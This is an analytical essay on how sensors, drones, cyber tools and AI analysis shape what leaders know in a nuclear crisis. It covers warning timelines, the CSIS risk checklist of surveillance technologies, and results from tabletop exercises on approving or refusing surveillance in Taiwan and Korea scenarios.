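# Situational Awareness in a Nuclear Crisis: How AI, Sensors, Drones and Cyber Tools Change What Leaders Know

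## What leaders need to know in a nuclear crisis

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which nuclear-armed states come so close to war that their leaders have to consider whether either side might use nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Situational awareness in such a crisis means knowing what is happening, including where forces are and whether an apparent attack is real. Governments learn this from satellites, radars, intelligence reports and diplomatic contacts, and increasingly from drones, cyber intrusion and artificial intelligence (AI).

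In a nuclear crisis, leaders need to know whether an attack is under way, where the adversary's nuclear forces are, and what the adversary intends. They also need to know whether their own forces, and the communications that reach them, are still intact, and how the adversary will interpret what they do next.

Sensors help leaders answer some questions better than others. An infrared satellite can detect a missile launch within about a minute. No instrument measures intent, so analysts infer it from movements, messages and past behaviour, and they can be wrong. How an adversary will interpret a move depends on what it can see and what it already fears, and outsiders know least about these things.

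The Pentagon treats much of this work as "situation monitoring", one of five functions of nuclear command and control (NC3 in US documents), the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a president directs nuclear forces. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the other four as planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. These functions are separate on paper, but Cortino and Murphy expect them to become hard to separate in a crisis, as officials try to reconcile conflicting inputs with little time.

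### From launch to leader

Early warning consists of the satellites, radars and procedures that detect missile launches and report them to leaders. Two accounts show fairly closely how the American system works. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives an unofficial minute-by-minute timeline for a Russian attack. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. ("NUDET" means nuclear detonation.) The instruction dates from 2011 and newer procedures may have replaced parts of it, though Hayes considers its basic design still relevant.

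Missile warning starts with infrared satellites, which detect the exhaust plume of a Russian long-range missile about a minute after launch. The missile's engines burn for the first four to seven minutes of flight. Crews on the ground distinguish the launch from background sources such as solar glare or the aurora, work out from its location and heading whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and pass the result to command centres. Strategic Command acknowledges in an instruction that crews can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but cannot reduce it to zero.

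On Blair's timeline, warning teams at Strategic Command and NORAD (the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command) must state by about minute four whether their confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile attack is none, medium or high. If it is medium or high, officials notify the president between minutes four and nine and connect whichever advisers they can reach to a conference call. The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the response options at around minute nine or ten.

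Ground radars next detect the missiles in mid-flight, between minutes ten and fifteen, and computers update the predicted impact areas. Radar works on a different physical principle from the satellite, so sunlight that fools an infrared detector should not also produce a radar track. US officials call this requirement "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains as drawing on two independent sources, such as infrared and radar. On Blair's timeline, however, the president is already hearing options before the radars detect the missiles.

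The target of an attack determines who makes the formal assessment. NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America, while regional commanders report on attacks against US forces and allies in their areas. Strategic Command assesses attacks on US spacecraft and takes over the other assessments if the responsible command cannot make them.

*Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a March 1980 memo to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, describes how the warning chain handled two missiles launched the previous night from a site in the Kuril Islands. Such launches were not unusual, but the range of possible tracks for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre convened a conference call, which Odom joined within a minute. They ended it five minutes later, once they had determined that both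 impacts were in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

Short-range missiles arrive so quickly that regional commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones in exchange. In peacetime an operator has to take two separate actions to release a regional missile report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one. Warning of an attack on the United States itself, by contrast, must be "unambiguous", though Hayes doubts that real information in a crisis will often meet that standard. The same satellites feed both kinds of warning, so a fault in them could affect both.

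Other governments may not have the same checks. China's system probably lacks the cross-check between different kinds of sensor, according to Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026). Postol (2022) estimates that Russian leaders would get seven to eight minutes of radar warning of a submarine-launched attack, a quarter to a third of the warning time US leaders have.

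### How long a leader has

Flight time sets the maximum time available for all of this. The figures below for ballistic missiles come from a Congressional Research Service primer on launch authority, Lewis's *Night of Murder*, and *Early Warning in South Asia* by Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003). Those for cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere under power, come from *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* (2026).

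| Missile and route | Approximate flight time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, Russia to the United States | 30 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| Submarine-launched missile from nearer US shores | 15 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| Submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory | 10 minutes | Lewis |
| Pakistani Shaheen to New Delhi | 7 minutes | Lewis |
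| Indian Pralay to Islamabad | under 6 minutes | Lewis |
| Fastest ballistic flight between India and Pakistan | 5 minutes | Mian and colleagues |
| Pakistani subsonic cruise missile to India | 10 to 15 minutes | *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression* |
| Indian BrahMos cruise missile to Pakistan | 2 to 5 minutes | *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression* |

Analysts disagree about how much of the half hour the president would have to make a decision. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten minutes. Blair has the president deliberating from about minute ten to minute seventeen, with radar updates arriving partway through. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm the attack and to launch. The estimates probably differ partly over whether listening to a briefing counts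 as deciding. A submarine-launched missile would leave less time under any of these estimates. If it landed after fifteen minutes, it would land before the president had given an order on Blair's timeline, although radars would presumably detect a nearer launch sooner.

These estimates all assume that the president wants to fire land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. According to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, the launch procedures take only two minutes for those missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones. However, a president may wait for better information, because US forces could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, as Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses agree that waiting is always an option, but add that it could leave the country worse off in some circumstances.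 The ten-minute limit on the decision therefore comes partly from physical limits and partly from a policy of keeping prompt launch available, and better sensors can help only with the physical limits.

Leaders in India and Pakistan would have very little time to respond to a missile warning. Scientific American reported that an early-warning radar India imported from Israel could determine a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch. If the flight lasts five minutes, that leaves just over three minutes for technicians to check the reading, reach the prime minister and get an answer. US crews once took eight minutes to establish that a warning was false. Lewis thinks it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either country's prime minister before the missile arrived.

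In March 2022, an Indian missile flew into Pakistan by mistake and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. According to Pakistani officials cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, the flight lasted 6 minutes 46 seconds, including 3 minutes 46 seconds in Pakistani airspace.

### What makes a crisis stable

When warning is this short, much depends on whether a country's weapons could survive a first strike. A second-strike force is made up of nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, as those on US missile submarines at sea probably could. Counterforce means attacking an adversary's nuclear weapons, by nuclear or other means, before the adversary can use them. An Indian strike on Pakistani missiles still in their garrisons would be an example. Crisis stability means that neither side has reason to strike first out of fear that the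 other is about to. Two rivals with missile submarines safely on patrol come close to it, because neither could disarm the other by striking first.

A dual-use system serves both nuclear and conventional missions, as the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites do by carrying US military communications for both. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state's deliberate act crosses the other side's threshold without the state expecting it to. A state would escalate inadvertently if it disabled an AEHF satellite to slow a conventional campaign and the United States mistook the loss for the start of a nuclear attack. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes this from deliberate escalation, which a state intends, and accidental escalation, which results from mistaken or unauthorised acts.

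Situational awareness can support either restraint or attack. A leader who knows that the adversary's missiles have not moved has a reason to wait, but a counterforce strike also requires knowing exactly where those missiles are.

### Why seeing more looked safe

For decades strategists mostly saw the reassuring side of strategic awareness. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Hersman, Younis and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of that view and of the doubts about it. The two-year study, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the University of California, Berkeley, describes how officials long saw almost no downside to such awareness. Accurate and timely warning made miscalculation less likely and gave leaders more time, which eased the pressure to use weapons before losing them.

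The sensors were not very provocative. They watched from orbit or from remote sites well outside the adversary's territory. They were passive, designed to detect an attack that had begun, and were of little use to anyone planning a first strike. They were also used almost entirely for nuclear warning, which helped protect them. As CSIS explains elsewhere, an enemy fighting a conventional war gained little by attacking such a system, because its loss would not hamper conventional operations and the attack would be an unmistakable sign that nuclear war was coming. Strategists call this kind of barrier to escalation a firebreak.

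There is a good case for missile-warning sensors, but they also made it possible to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US documents, the first warning radars gave commanders about fifteen minutes of notice, enough for a rudimentary ability to launch on warning. Infrared satellites made that option more robust from the early 1970s. A country with this ability does not need to fear losing its missiles on the ground, but it can also fire in response to a mistaken warning.

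### Three periods

Hersman and colleagues divide the history into three rough periods, and their argument is that the reassuring case fits the earliest one best.

From about 1950 to 1990, nuclear warning systems were largely separate from other systems. In 1957, the United States and Canada completed a line of 57 Arctic radar stations to watch for Soviet bombers. That same year, the Soviet Union developed an intercontinental missile, which those radars could not detect. The US Air Force therefore built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, with sites in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, and finished it in 1961. Infrared satellites followed in the 1970s. Seismometers and underwater listening stations provided further information. Because these systems were remote and compartmentalised, leaders could have high confidence in the data, and an adversary had few ways to tamper with it.

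Between 1990 and 2020, US nuclear and conventional command-and-control systems merged. In the Gulf War of 1991, US commanders used strategic systems for conventional purposes, especially to aim precision weapons, and they continued to do so in Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States also gave up several nuclear-only communications systems, including a rocket that could broadcast launch orders if other links failed, and came to rely on Milstar and AEHF satellites that served all types of forces. By 2018, Hersman and colleagues note, nearly every command-and-control asset in the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy was dual-use; the exceptions were the controls on the delivery systems. This did not seem dangerous at the time because the opponents in those wars had no nuclear weapons.

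Since 2020, warning systems have also had to deal with manoeuvring hypersonic weapons and long-range cruise missiles, which can evade the older radars and satellites. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably reach their targets undetected, and Hayes doubts that a warning system built around ballistic missiles can cope with cruise missiles and drones. Hersman and colleagues expect the United States to rely on conventional surveillance to help fill this gap, including tools that are more visible or intrusive. Nuclear warning would then depend on conventional sensors, just as conventional forces depend on strategic satellites. Some of the conventional sensors may have to enter the adversary's airspace, waters or computer networks to be useful.

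The dates of these periods are approximate. Hersman and colleagues note that US early-warning satellites served a purely nuclear purpose until the 1980s, so some of the mixing of nuclear and conventional roles began before their second period. Older equipment also remains in use. Cortino and Murphy describe US command and control as a patchwork that grew over decades, and the Pentagon is still replacing its infrared satellites with successors that keep watch from orbit in much the same way. The third period was partly a forecast when the study appeared. Hersman and colleagues left open whether the new tools amounted to evolution or revolution, and they cited fears, not borne out since, that an "AI winter" would slow progress.

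Even with these qualifications, what surveillance involves has changed. A radar in Greenland could watch for an attack without doing anything to the Soviet Union, but a drone over a missile base or an intrusion into a command network is an act that the other side may discover and have to interpret. Hersman and colleagues describe three ways such acts could lead to escalation, which they call provocation, entanglement and information complexity. They also warn that leaders who refuse these tools for fear of provoking the adversary may miscalculate because they lack information. Anyone planning or approving surveillance therefore has to judge when seeing more makes a crisis safer and when it makes it more dangerous.

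## Comparing what each technology reveals and what it risks

An official who needs to know whether an adversary's missiles have left their base could send a drone, point a radar satellite at the base or break into a command network. These methods would differ in the quality of the information they provide and the dangers of using them. To make such comparisons, Hersman and colleagues judged 28 technologies, from undersea drones to plants engineered to detect radiation, against the same six possible benefits and eight possible risks for the 2020 CSIS study. They also presented these technologies to participants in the study's crisis exercises.

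### The checklist

In *Understanding Situational Awareness Technologies and the Emerging Situational Awareness Ecosystem*, the study's chapter on the tools, Hersman and colleagues separate platforms from "critical enablers". A platform is the satellite, drone or planted device that gets close enough to a target to collect information. A critical enabler is the sensor or software that collects or analyses the data, such as a radar or an AI program that searches images. The split is mainly for ease of analysis, since a sensor is useless until a platform puts it in position. A few of the 28 technologies belong to neither group because they defend against an adversary's activities or degrade what it can see. These include spoofing (sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine) and satellite jamming.

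The six benefits describe what makes a tool good at collecting information. Vantage or range is where a sensor can look from and how far it can see. Speed is how quickly a leader learns of an adversary's action. Undetectability is how hard it is for the adversary to notice the collection, and precision is the detail and quality of the result. Persistence means watching without gaps. A Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, can stay airborne for more than 34 hours. Resilience means the system keeps working when parts of it fail. The Pentagon tested this in October 2016, when an F/A-18 fighter ejected 103 small drones that flew as a swarm and could re-form by themselves.

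Hersman and colleagues define the risks in *Risk Factors of Situational Awareness Technology and Strategic Stability*. They ask how far a technology is:

- predictive: it lets a state anticipate the adversary's actions instead of reacting to them;
- preemptive: it lets a state act against a move before the adversary completes it;
- action-enabling: it creates new military options;
- intrusive: it has to enter the adversary's territory, airspace, waters or networks;
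- destructive: it can disable or degrade an adversary's system, even if only for a while;
- clandestine: its value depends on secrecy, and discovery would do serious harm;
- vulnerable: the adversary can stop it from working, for instance by shooting it down or blinding it;
- dual-use: it serves both conventional and nuclear missions.

Predictive, preemptive and action-enabling tools are easy to confuse. Software that detects signs of an adversary mobilising is predictive, but it doesn't provide a way to stop the mobilisation. A drone that detects mobile missiles leaving their garrison is preemptive if its owner can destroy the missiles, or the road, before they disperse. Taking control of a satellite by spoofing its command signal is action-enabling, even if it doesn't help anyone predict anything. In all these cases, the danger lies in what the owner may be tempted to do with the new knowledge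 or access. With an intrusive or destructive tool, much of the danger also lies in how the other side reacts.

Hersman and colleagues assign each of 28 technologies one or two dominant benefits and two or three dominant risks. Their ratings for ten of the technologies are below.

| Technology | Use in a crisis | Dominant benefits | Dominant risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude, long-endurance drone | Watch forces on land or at sea | Vantage or range, precision | Intrusive, vulnerable |
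| Air drone swarm | Watch targets at close range | Vantage or range, resilience | Intrusive, action-enabling |
| Autonomous undersea drone | Track submarines and ships | Vantage or range, persistence | Intrusive, preemptive |
| Undersea drone net | Monitor chokepoints | Persistence, precision | Preemptive, clandestine |
| Small-satellite constellation | Watch targets from orbit | Persistence, resilience | Preemptive, dual-use |
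| Radar imaging (synthetic aperture radar) | Find mobile missiles, even through cloud | Precision | Dual-use, preemptive |
| AI analysis | Find patterns and anomalies in data | Speed, precision | Predictive, vulnerable |
| Cyber surveillance | Learn the adversary's plans and intentions | Undetectability, persistence | Intrusive, clandestine |
| Spoofing | Feed false data or commands to a system | Vantage or range, precision | Intrusive, action-enabling, destructive |
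| Satellite jamming | Disrupt warning or communications | Persistence, resilience | Action-enabling, destructive |

Across the 28 technologies, "intrusive" is the most common dominant risk, with 14 entries. "Preemptive" has 11 and "dual-use" has 10, while "predictive" and "destructive" have three each.

### Three pathways to escalation

These labels describe tools, and a tool's intrusiveness does not by itself start a war. *Pathways to Escalation*, by Hersman and colleagues, explains how using an intrusive tool might lead to one.

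Provocation is escalation that occurs because surveillance looks to the watched state like preparation for an attack, or because it shows the watching state a chance to strike first that it had not been looking for. Drones make the watched state more likely to react. Governments send them more readily because no pilot is at risk, and the other side may be more willing to shoot at them for the same reason. Armed and unarmed models also look much alike. Cyber intrusions pose a similar problem because an intruder who enters a network to read messages can later add software that sabotages it.

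The danger of surveilling nuclear forces depends on which states are involved. Two powers with secure second-strike forces can learn a good deal about each other's weapons without either fearing disarmament. A state with few weapons has more reason to fear it. If North Korea believed that the United States could track and destroy its mobile missiles, it might assume that any American surveillance aircraft in its airspace was hunting them, whatever the aircraft's real mission.

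Entanglement is the escalation risk that arises when states cannot tell nuclear systems from conventional ones, or threats to one from threats to the other. If an undersea drone follows conventionally armed submarines into a port that also houses ballistic missile submarines, their owner cannot know which type the drone was sent to track. Defensive systems can cause the same confusion. The United States deployed a missile-defence battery in South Korea against North Korean short-range missiles, but Chinese officials worried that its radar could also observe China's missile tests and so weaken China's deterrent. Hersman and colleagues doubt that governments can do much to separate nuclear and conventional systems, since US forces could hardly fight a conventional war without the systems that serve both purposes.

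Information complexity is the risk that a crisis escalates because leaders can't seek, manage or interpret information well. Too much or too little information can leave them unable to decide in time. It can also make them fall back on their prejudices, so that sceptics of an unfamiliar system ignore its reports and enthusiasts accept them unchecked. During the Suez Crisis and the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the Soviet Union appeared to be about to intervene in Egypt because a Soviet naval exercise happened to coincide with the crash of a British jet in Syria and mistaken radar reports of Soviet troop movements.

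The experimental support for this pathway comes from outside nuclear crises. In one study that Hersman and colleagues cite, people given more relevant information during simulated command tasks performed no better and reported less situational awareness and less trust in their teammates. Training may reduce bias. Morewedge and colleagues tested interactive games with personal feedback against six cognitive biases in 2015. Players' bias fell by over 30 percent right after the games, and two to three months later it was still more than 20 percent lower than before. It is unknown whether the effect would hold under the stress of a nuclear crisis.

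### One drone flight, seen from both sides

Hersman and colleagues show how the risks interact by imagining that State A sends a high-altitude drone over State B. Suppose B has a small nuclear arsenal on mobile launchers, and A wants to know whether the launchers have left their garrison.

The drone appeals to A because it can watch the garrison in detail for many hours. If nothing moves, A has a good reason to wait. If the launchers do move, A learns where they are, at least for the moment, and may be tempted to destroy them with conventional weapons and end the crisis before B can act. A's leaders might even regard such a strike as limited and controllable, which Hersman and colleagues consider part of the strike's appeal.

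B sees a drone that has violated its airspace and is circling near its nuclear forces. B does not know what orders the drone's operators have, and may not know whether it is armed. B's leaders could treat the flight as an act of war or as preparation for an attack. They could also disperse the launchers to protect them. But A sent the drone to look for moving launchers, and may conclude that it has to strike before it loses track of them.

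B may instead shoot the drone down, which is not hard with modern air defences. Shooting it down kills no one, so B may expect A to let the matter go. But A has lost its view of the garrison just when it has most reason to worry about it. It must either accept the loss or escalate, and neither choice is automatic. After Iran shot down a US Global Hawk in June 2019, the United States reportedly planned strikes on Iranian military sites, and the president called them off at the last minute.

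The checklist is useful here because it prompts A to look for other ways to answer the question. A radar satellite could also look for the launchers, without entering B's airspace or giving B's air defences a target. This would be much less provocative, but A would still know where the launchers were and would be just as tempted to strike them. The drone is therefore worth using only if it adds something to the satellite's coverage, such as hours of unbroken observation, and A needs that enough to risk a shoot-down. B might also tolerate being watched in some situations, such as when it has promised to keep its launchers in garrison and open surveillance could confirm that they are there.

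### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are the study team's judgments, without weights or probabilities. They don't show whether an intrusive and vulnerable tool is more dangerous than a preemptive and dual-use one, or how likely either is to cause escalation, so adding up the labels would be meaningless. An official can use the ratings to spot a danger that a proposal doesn't address, but not to rank proposals.

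The risk labels are also coarse. Seven of the 28 technologies have the same pair of dominant risks, preemptive and dual-use. These seven include radar imaging, which can follow a moving missile launcher, and the gravity gradiometer, which finds tunnels by measuring small differences in the density of the ground. An adversary is unlikely to fear the two equally.

A bigger problem is that much of the risk depends on how a government uses a technology. Hersman and colleagues rate pseudosatellites (drones that fly above 65,000 feet for days or weeks) as intrusive, yet elsewhere praise their ability to look sideways at a target without flying over it. They don't list "destructive" among the dominant risks of cyber surveillance, although their example of a destructive tool is a cyber exploit that alters an adversary's messages. A rating for each proposed mission against a named adversary would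 be more informative than a rating for each technology.

The table treats each technology separately, but governments also use them together. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, criticizes a collection of academic papers on emerging technology for the same omission, and asks how a cyberattack combined with a hypersonic missile would affect crisis stability. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022) argue in *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* that such interactions could significantly affect nuclear decisions, particularly when a regional conventional war is escalating. The CSIS study allows for combinations in its pathways but not in its ratings. Hersman and colleagues also acknowledge in the study's *Introduction* that they used only unclassified sources, so some of the technologies may have been more advanced than they knew.

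Hersman and colleagues wrongly state that researchers have cloned qubits, the basic units of quantum information, which they say may allow undetectable hacking of both traditional and quantum computers. The no-cloning theorem, which physicists proved in 1982, rules out any device that perfectly copies an unknown quantum state. Any two quantum states have an overlap, *s*, which is 0 if a measurement can always distinguish them and 1 if they are identical. A perfect copier would turn one example of each state into two, which would change the overlap from *s* to *s*². But a quantum operation of this kind cannot change an overlap, so *s* must equal *s*², which is true only if *s* is 0 or 1. The device therefore could not copy both states in any pair that partly overlaps, and quantum encryption relies on such states.

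The study lists "undetectability" as one of two benefits of quantum computing, but the evidence it cites does not support this. In the 2017 paper that it cites, Bouchard and colleagues made imperfect copies of quantum states. Imperfect copying introduces errors, which reveal an eavesdropper to the users of a quantum-encrypted link. The result also has no bearing on ordinary computers, whose data anyone with access can already copy.

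### What has happened to the 28

Some of the study's examples were already out of date in 2020. As examples of next-generation autonomous aircraft, it lists the MQ-1 Predator, which the US Air Force retired in 2018, and the MQ-X, which the Air Force cancelled in 2012. Its examples of cyber surveillance are EternalSynergy and DoublePulsar, two hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. Other technologies on the list, including radar imaging, satellite jamming and high-altitude drones, were in service well before the study appeared.

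Progress since then has been uneven. The US Air Force has retired most of its Global Hawks. In 2022 the Navy proposed cancelling its large undersea drone, which Hersman and colleagues had not expected to reach production before the mid-2020s. Pseudosatellites have done better than expected. Hersman and colleagues envisaged flights of over three weeks, and Airbus's Zephyr stayed up for 64 days in 2022. Project Maven, the study's example of AI analysis, has grown from a pilot programme into a system that US commands use widely.

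The project's website, *A study on Situational Awareness and Strategic Stability*, places AI-assisted probing of computer networks in 2025, autonomous drone swarms in 2030 and constellations of tens or hundreds of small satellites in 2035. The AI date was about right, but the satellite date was far too late, since the company Planet was already operating more than a hundred small imaging satellites in 2017. CSIS no longer updates the site, so the ratings reflect how things looked in 2020.

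Hersman and colleagues left it to hindsight to judge whether the new tools are an "evolution", which leaves leaders with much the same problems as before, or a "revolution", which transforms how governments manage conflicts. So far, "evolution" fairly describes the aircraft and undersea vehicles, several of which have arrived late or not at all. AI has changed much faster. The study's evidence for a slowdown included chip designers' trouble at the seven-nanometre scale, and manufacturers have since gone well beyond that scale.

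### Does technology drive escalation?

The checklist is based on the assumption that the choice of tool makes a real difference to whether a crisis escalates. Some scholars think it matters much less than what governments want. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined three Cold War cases and found little support for the idea that new technology is an independent, primary cause of escalation that states would otherwise have avoided. She regards it as an "intervening variable" that transmits or strengthens pressures that begin elsewhere. According to Grauer, the technologies in her cases were nuclear weapons, precision targeting and the means to attack command systems. Political and military leaders chose to develop all of these technologies, which could speed up escalation that had separate political and military causes.

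In *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a talk presenting preliminary findings, Talmadge said that where new technology and escalation were linked, policymakers had usually created the link deliberately rather than through mistakes or accidents. This is in tension with the CSIS study, much of which describes misunderstanding.

Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, also gives politics more weight than technology. He disputes the "use or lose" argument that a state will fire its weapons if it fears losing them, arguing that such a state has many other options and that starting a nuclear war is the most harmful and riskiest of them. He notes that Moscow initiated 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents, which suggests to him that a state's ambitions matter more than its equipment.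 He therefore expects new technology to be stabilising in the hands of the United States and its allies, and dangerous in those of Russia and China.

Kroenig is right that "use or lose" leaves out most of what a frightened government can do. But some alternatives, such as dispersing missiles, can also alarm the other side, as in the drone example. His confidence in American restraint doesn't help much if the adversary doesn't share it. North Korea would judge a drone over its missile bases by its own view of American intentions.

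Talmadge's evidence is harder to dismiss, though it does not directly test the CSIS argument. Her cases concern escalation within wars and technologies for attack, while CSIS focuses mostly on surveillance during a crisis. An intervening variable can also matter a great deal to the person who controls it. An official choosing between a drone and a satellite can avoid giving the adversary another reason to shoot, even though the official cannot change what the adversary wants.

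More recently, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argued in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that new technologies affect stability by creating incentives to strike first, making misperception and accidents more likely, and changing how leaders think. The last effect answers Talmadge and Kroenig most directly because, on this account, technology influences the political decisions they emphasise as well as transmitting the effects of those decisions. Leaders who have less time and more data tend to rely on mental shortcuts, and unfamiliar systems can make them too trusting or too dismissive.

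Trinkunas and Lin also set out the opposite case. Better surveillance can give leaders more time, cyber espionage can improve their understanding of an adversary's intentions, and deception can protect mobile missiles from an attacker's sensors. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* adds that satellite images let outsiders check Russia's nuclear threats against what its forces are doing. Trinkunas and Lin note that, by early 2026, the use of cyber operations, satellite intelligence and advanced missiles in the Ukraine war had not contributed to nuclear escalation, which offers some support for this view. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the war is weaker evidence about what would happen if two nuclear-armed states were searching for each other's missiles.

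## Approving or refusing surveillance in the CSIS exercises

Between February and October 2019, CSIS asked nearly 150 people to decide which surveillance tools the United States should use in a crisis with a nuclear-armed adversary. They took part in eight tabletop exercises, in which players take on roles and talk through an invented crisis. *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways*, the CSIS study's chapter on the results, explains that real cases were too few or too old to test the risks on the study's checklist.

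### How the exercises worked

CSIS divided the players into two teams. The technology team represented the parts of the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon that gather information. It drew up a collection plan, a proposed set of surveillance tools and targets, and presented it to the policy team. The policy team played a Deputies Committee, a group of senior officials from several departments who advise the president. It discussed each item and approved or refused it. It could attach conditions, called guardrails, to the tools it approved, such as a ban on entering the adversary's airspace. The technology team could argue for its plan and answer questions but could not vote.

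Five of the exercises used a scenario called "Blind Spot", set in 2024. After Chinese and Taiwanese naval ships come too close in the Taiwan Strait, China demands that Taiwan withdraw its navy from the strait. It also brings forward an annual live-fire exercise and extends its air defence identification zone, where it requires aircraft to identify themselves. Twelve hours before play begins, US ships near Taiwan report serious satellite navigation errors, and several US satellites stop sending images of the region. The president wants to protect US forces, limit China's influence and reassure allies while avoiding escalation.

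The other three exercises used "Risky Business", set in 2025. North Korea attacks a South Korean island, takes 50 marines hostage and demands economic relief. When it doesn't get that relief, its troops cross the demilitarized zone and occupy a ridge 20 kilometres inside South Korea. American reinforcements are 30 days away, according to *Key Takeaways from Under the Nuclear Shadow* by Hersman, Younis and colleagues. The president wants to restore the previous border without a wide conventional war and without North Korea using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

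The hosts included the University of California, Berkeley, the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, the National Defense University and the Kings Bay submarine base. Some players were senior experts with long experience in government, and others were young scholars, researchers or military operators. CSIS told them to assume they could use every tool offered.

### The votes

The table shows how many proposals policy teams approved out of those they considered. A team could vote several times on one kind of tool because the technologists proposed different models and missions.

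| Tool | Taiwan scenario | Korean scenario | Typical guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air drones | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 | Stay out of the adversary's airspace; tell the adversary that a swarm is unarmed |
| Undersea drones | 9 of 15 | 1 of 3 | Stay outside territorial waters; watch only chokepoints in international waters |
| Surface drones | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 | Stay in international or contested waters |
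| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 | Send a diplomatic message; watch naval forces first and nuclear forces last |
| Cyber exploits | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 | Collect passively; save the exploit for later |
| AI analysis | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 | Test before the crisis; share results with allies but not methods |
| Manned stealth aircraft | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 | Stay out of Chinese airspace |
| Placed sensors | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 | Have allied special forces plant them; inform the ally first |

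Policy teams approved 78 of the 124 proposals in the table, or 63 percent. The rate was 59 percent in the Taiwan scenario and 69 percent in the Korean one. The players' caution is easier to see in the guardrails they set than in these rates. According to CSIS, they attached territorial limits to every air drone they approved and never allowed a drone, aircraft or vessel into the adversary's recognised airspace or waters.

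These limits make the approval figures hard to interpret. A drone that has to stay over South Korea can look across the border at an angle, but mountains would hide some of the missile sites. The technologists might then have permission to fly but be unable to answer the question that prompted the flight. CSIS counts this as an approval, just as it would if the limit had not affected the mission.

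Some guardrails set priorities among targets. Players who approved small satellites wanted them to watch naval forces first, conventional ground forces second and nuclear forces last. This order is odd because a leader in a crisis that might turn nuclear would badly want to know if nuclear forces were moving. Players presumably put nuclear forces last because watching them seemed the most provocative.

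The placed sensors are an exception to the concern about borders. They are wireless devices the size of a credit card that someone has to place near a target, such as a nuclear fuel plant. Policy teams in the Korean scenario approved them both times, on the understanding that allied special forces would place them. CSIS reports that players sometimes viewed aircraft with more suspicion than devices hidden inside the adversary's territory.

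### How players judged the risks

Internationally recognised borders mattered most to the policy teams. They treated crossing one as a legal provocation, on top of any effect it might have on the crisis. They worried less about areas the adversary had only recently claimed, such as China's extended air defence zone, even when the adversary was enforcing the claim aggressively. There they preferred tools the adversary could see, because an open patrol could also show that the United States rejected the claim.

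Policy teams worried more about aircraft than vessels. If an adversary shot down an aircraft, the public would hear about it and the president might feel obliged to respond. Even when teams approved an air drone, they debated it longer than other parts of the plan. They thought the United States could deny involvement with a lost undersea drone, that news of the loss would be less likely to spread on social media, and that the adversary would find it harder to recover the wreck and study the technology. After a Taiwan exercise, one player also suggested that more surveillance at sea seemed proportionate because the crisis had begun there.

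An adversary that found an undersea drone might not be able to tell whether it was armed, so policy teams generally kept these drones away from sensitive targets. They preferred nets of slow or stationary undersea drones that would watch chokepoints. CSIS says they approved these nets all four times in the Taiwan scenario, but approved autonomous undersea drones with advanced sensors only a third of the time in either scenario, even though the autonomous drones would have supplied far more useful information.

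Stealth did little to win approval for a proposal. Policy players accepted that a stealthy aircraft might be harder to shoot down but doubted it would escape detection. If the adversary discovered a secret flight, it might also be more alarmed than by an open one. Some players therefore preferred manned aircraft to drones, reasoning that an adversary would hesitate to kill a pilot and would see the flight as a sign of resolve. One group, which met after Iran shot down the Global Hawk, wanted manned aircraft to enter the contested area before any drones did. CSIS thinks this preference may have reflected the recent news more than the scenario.

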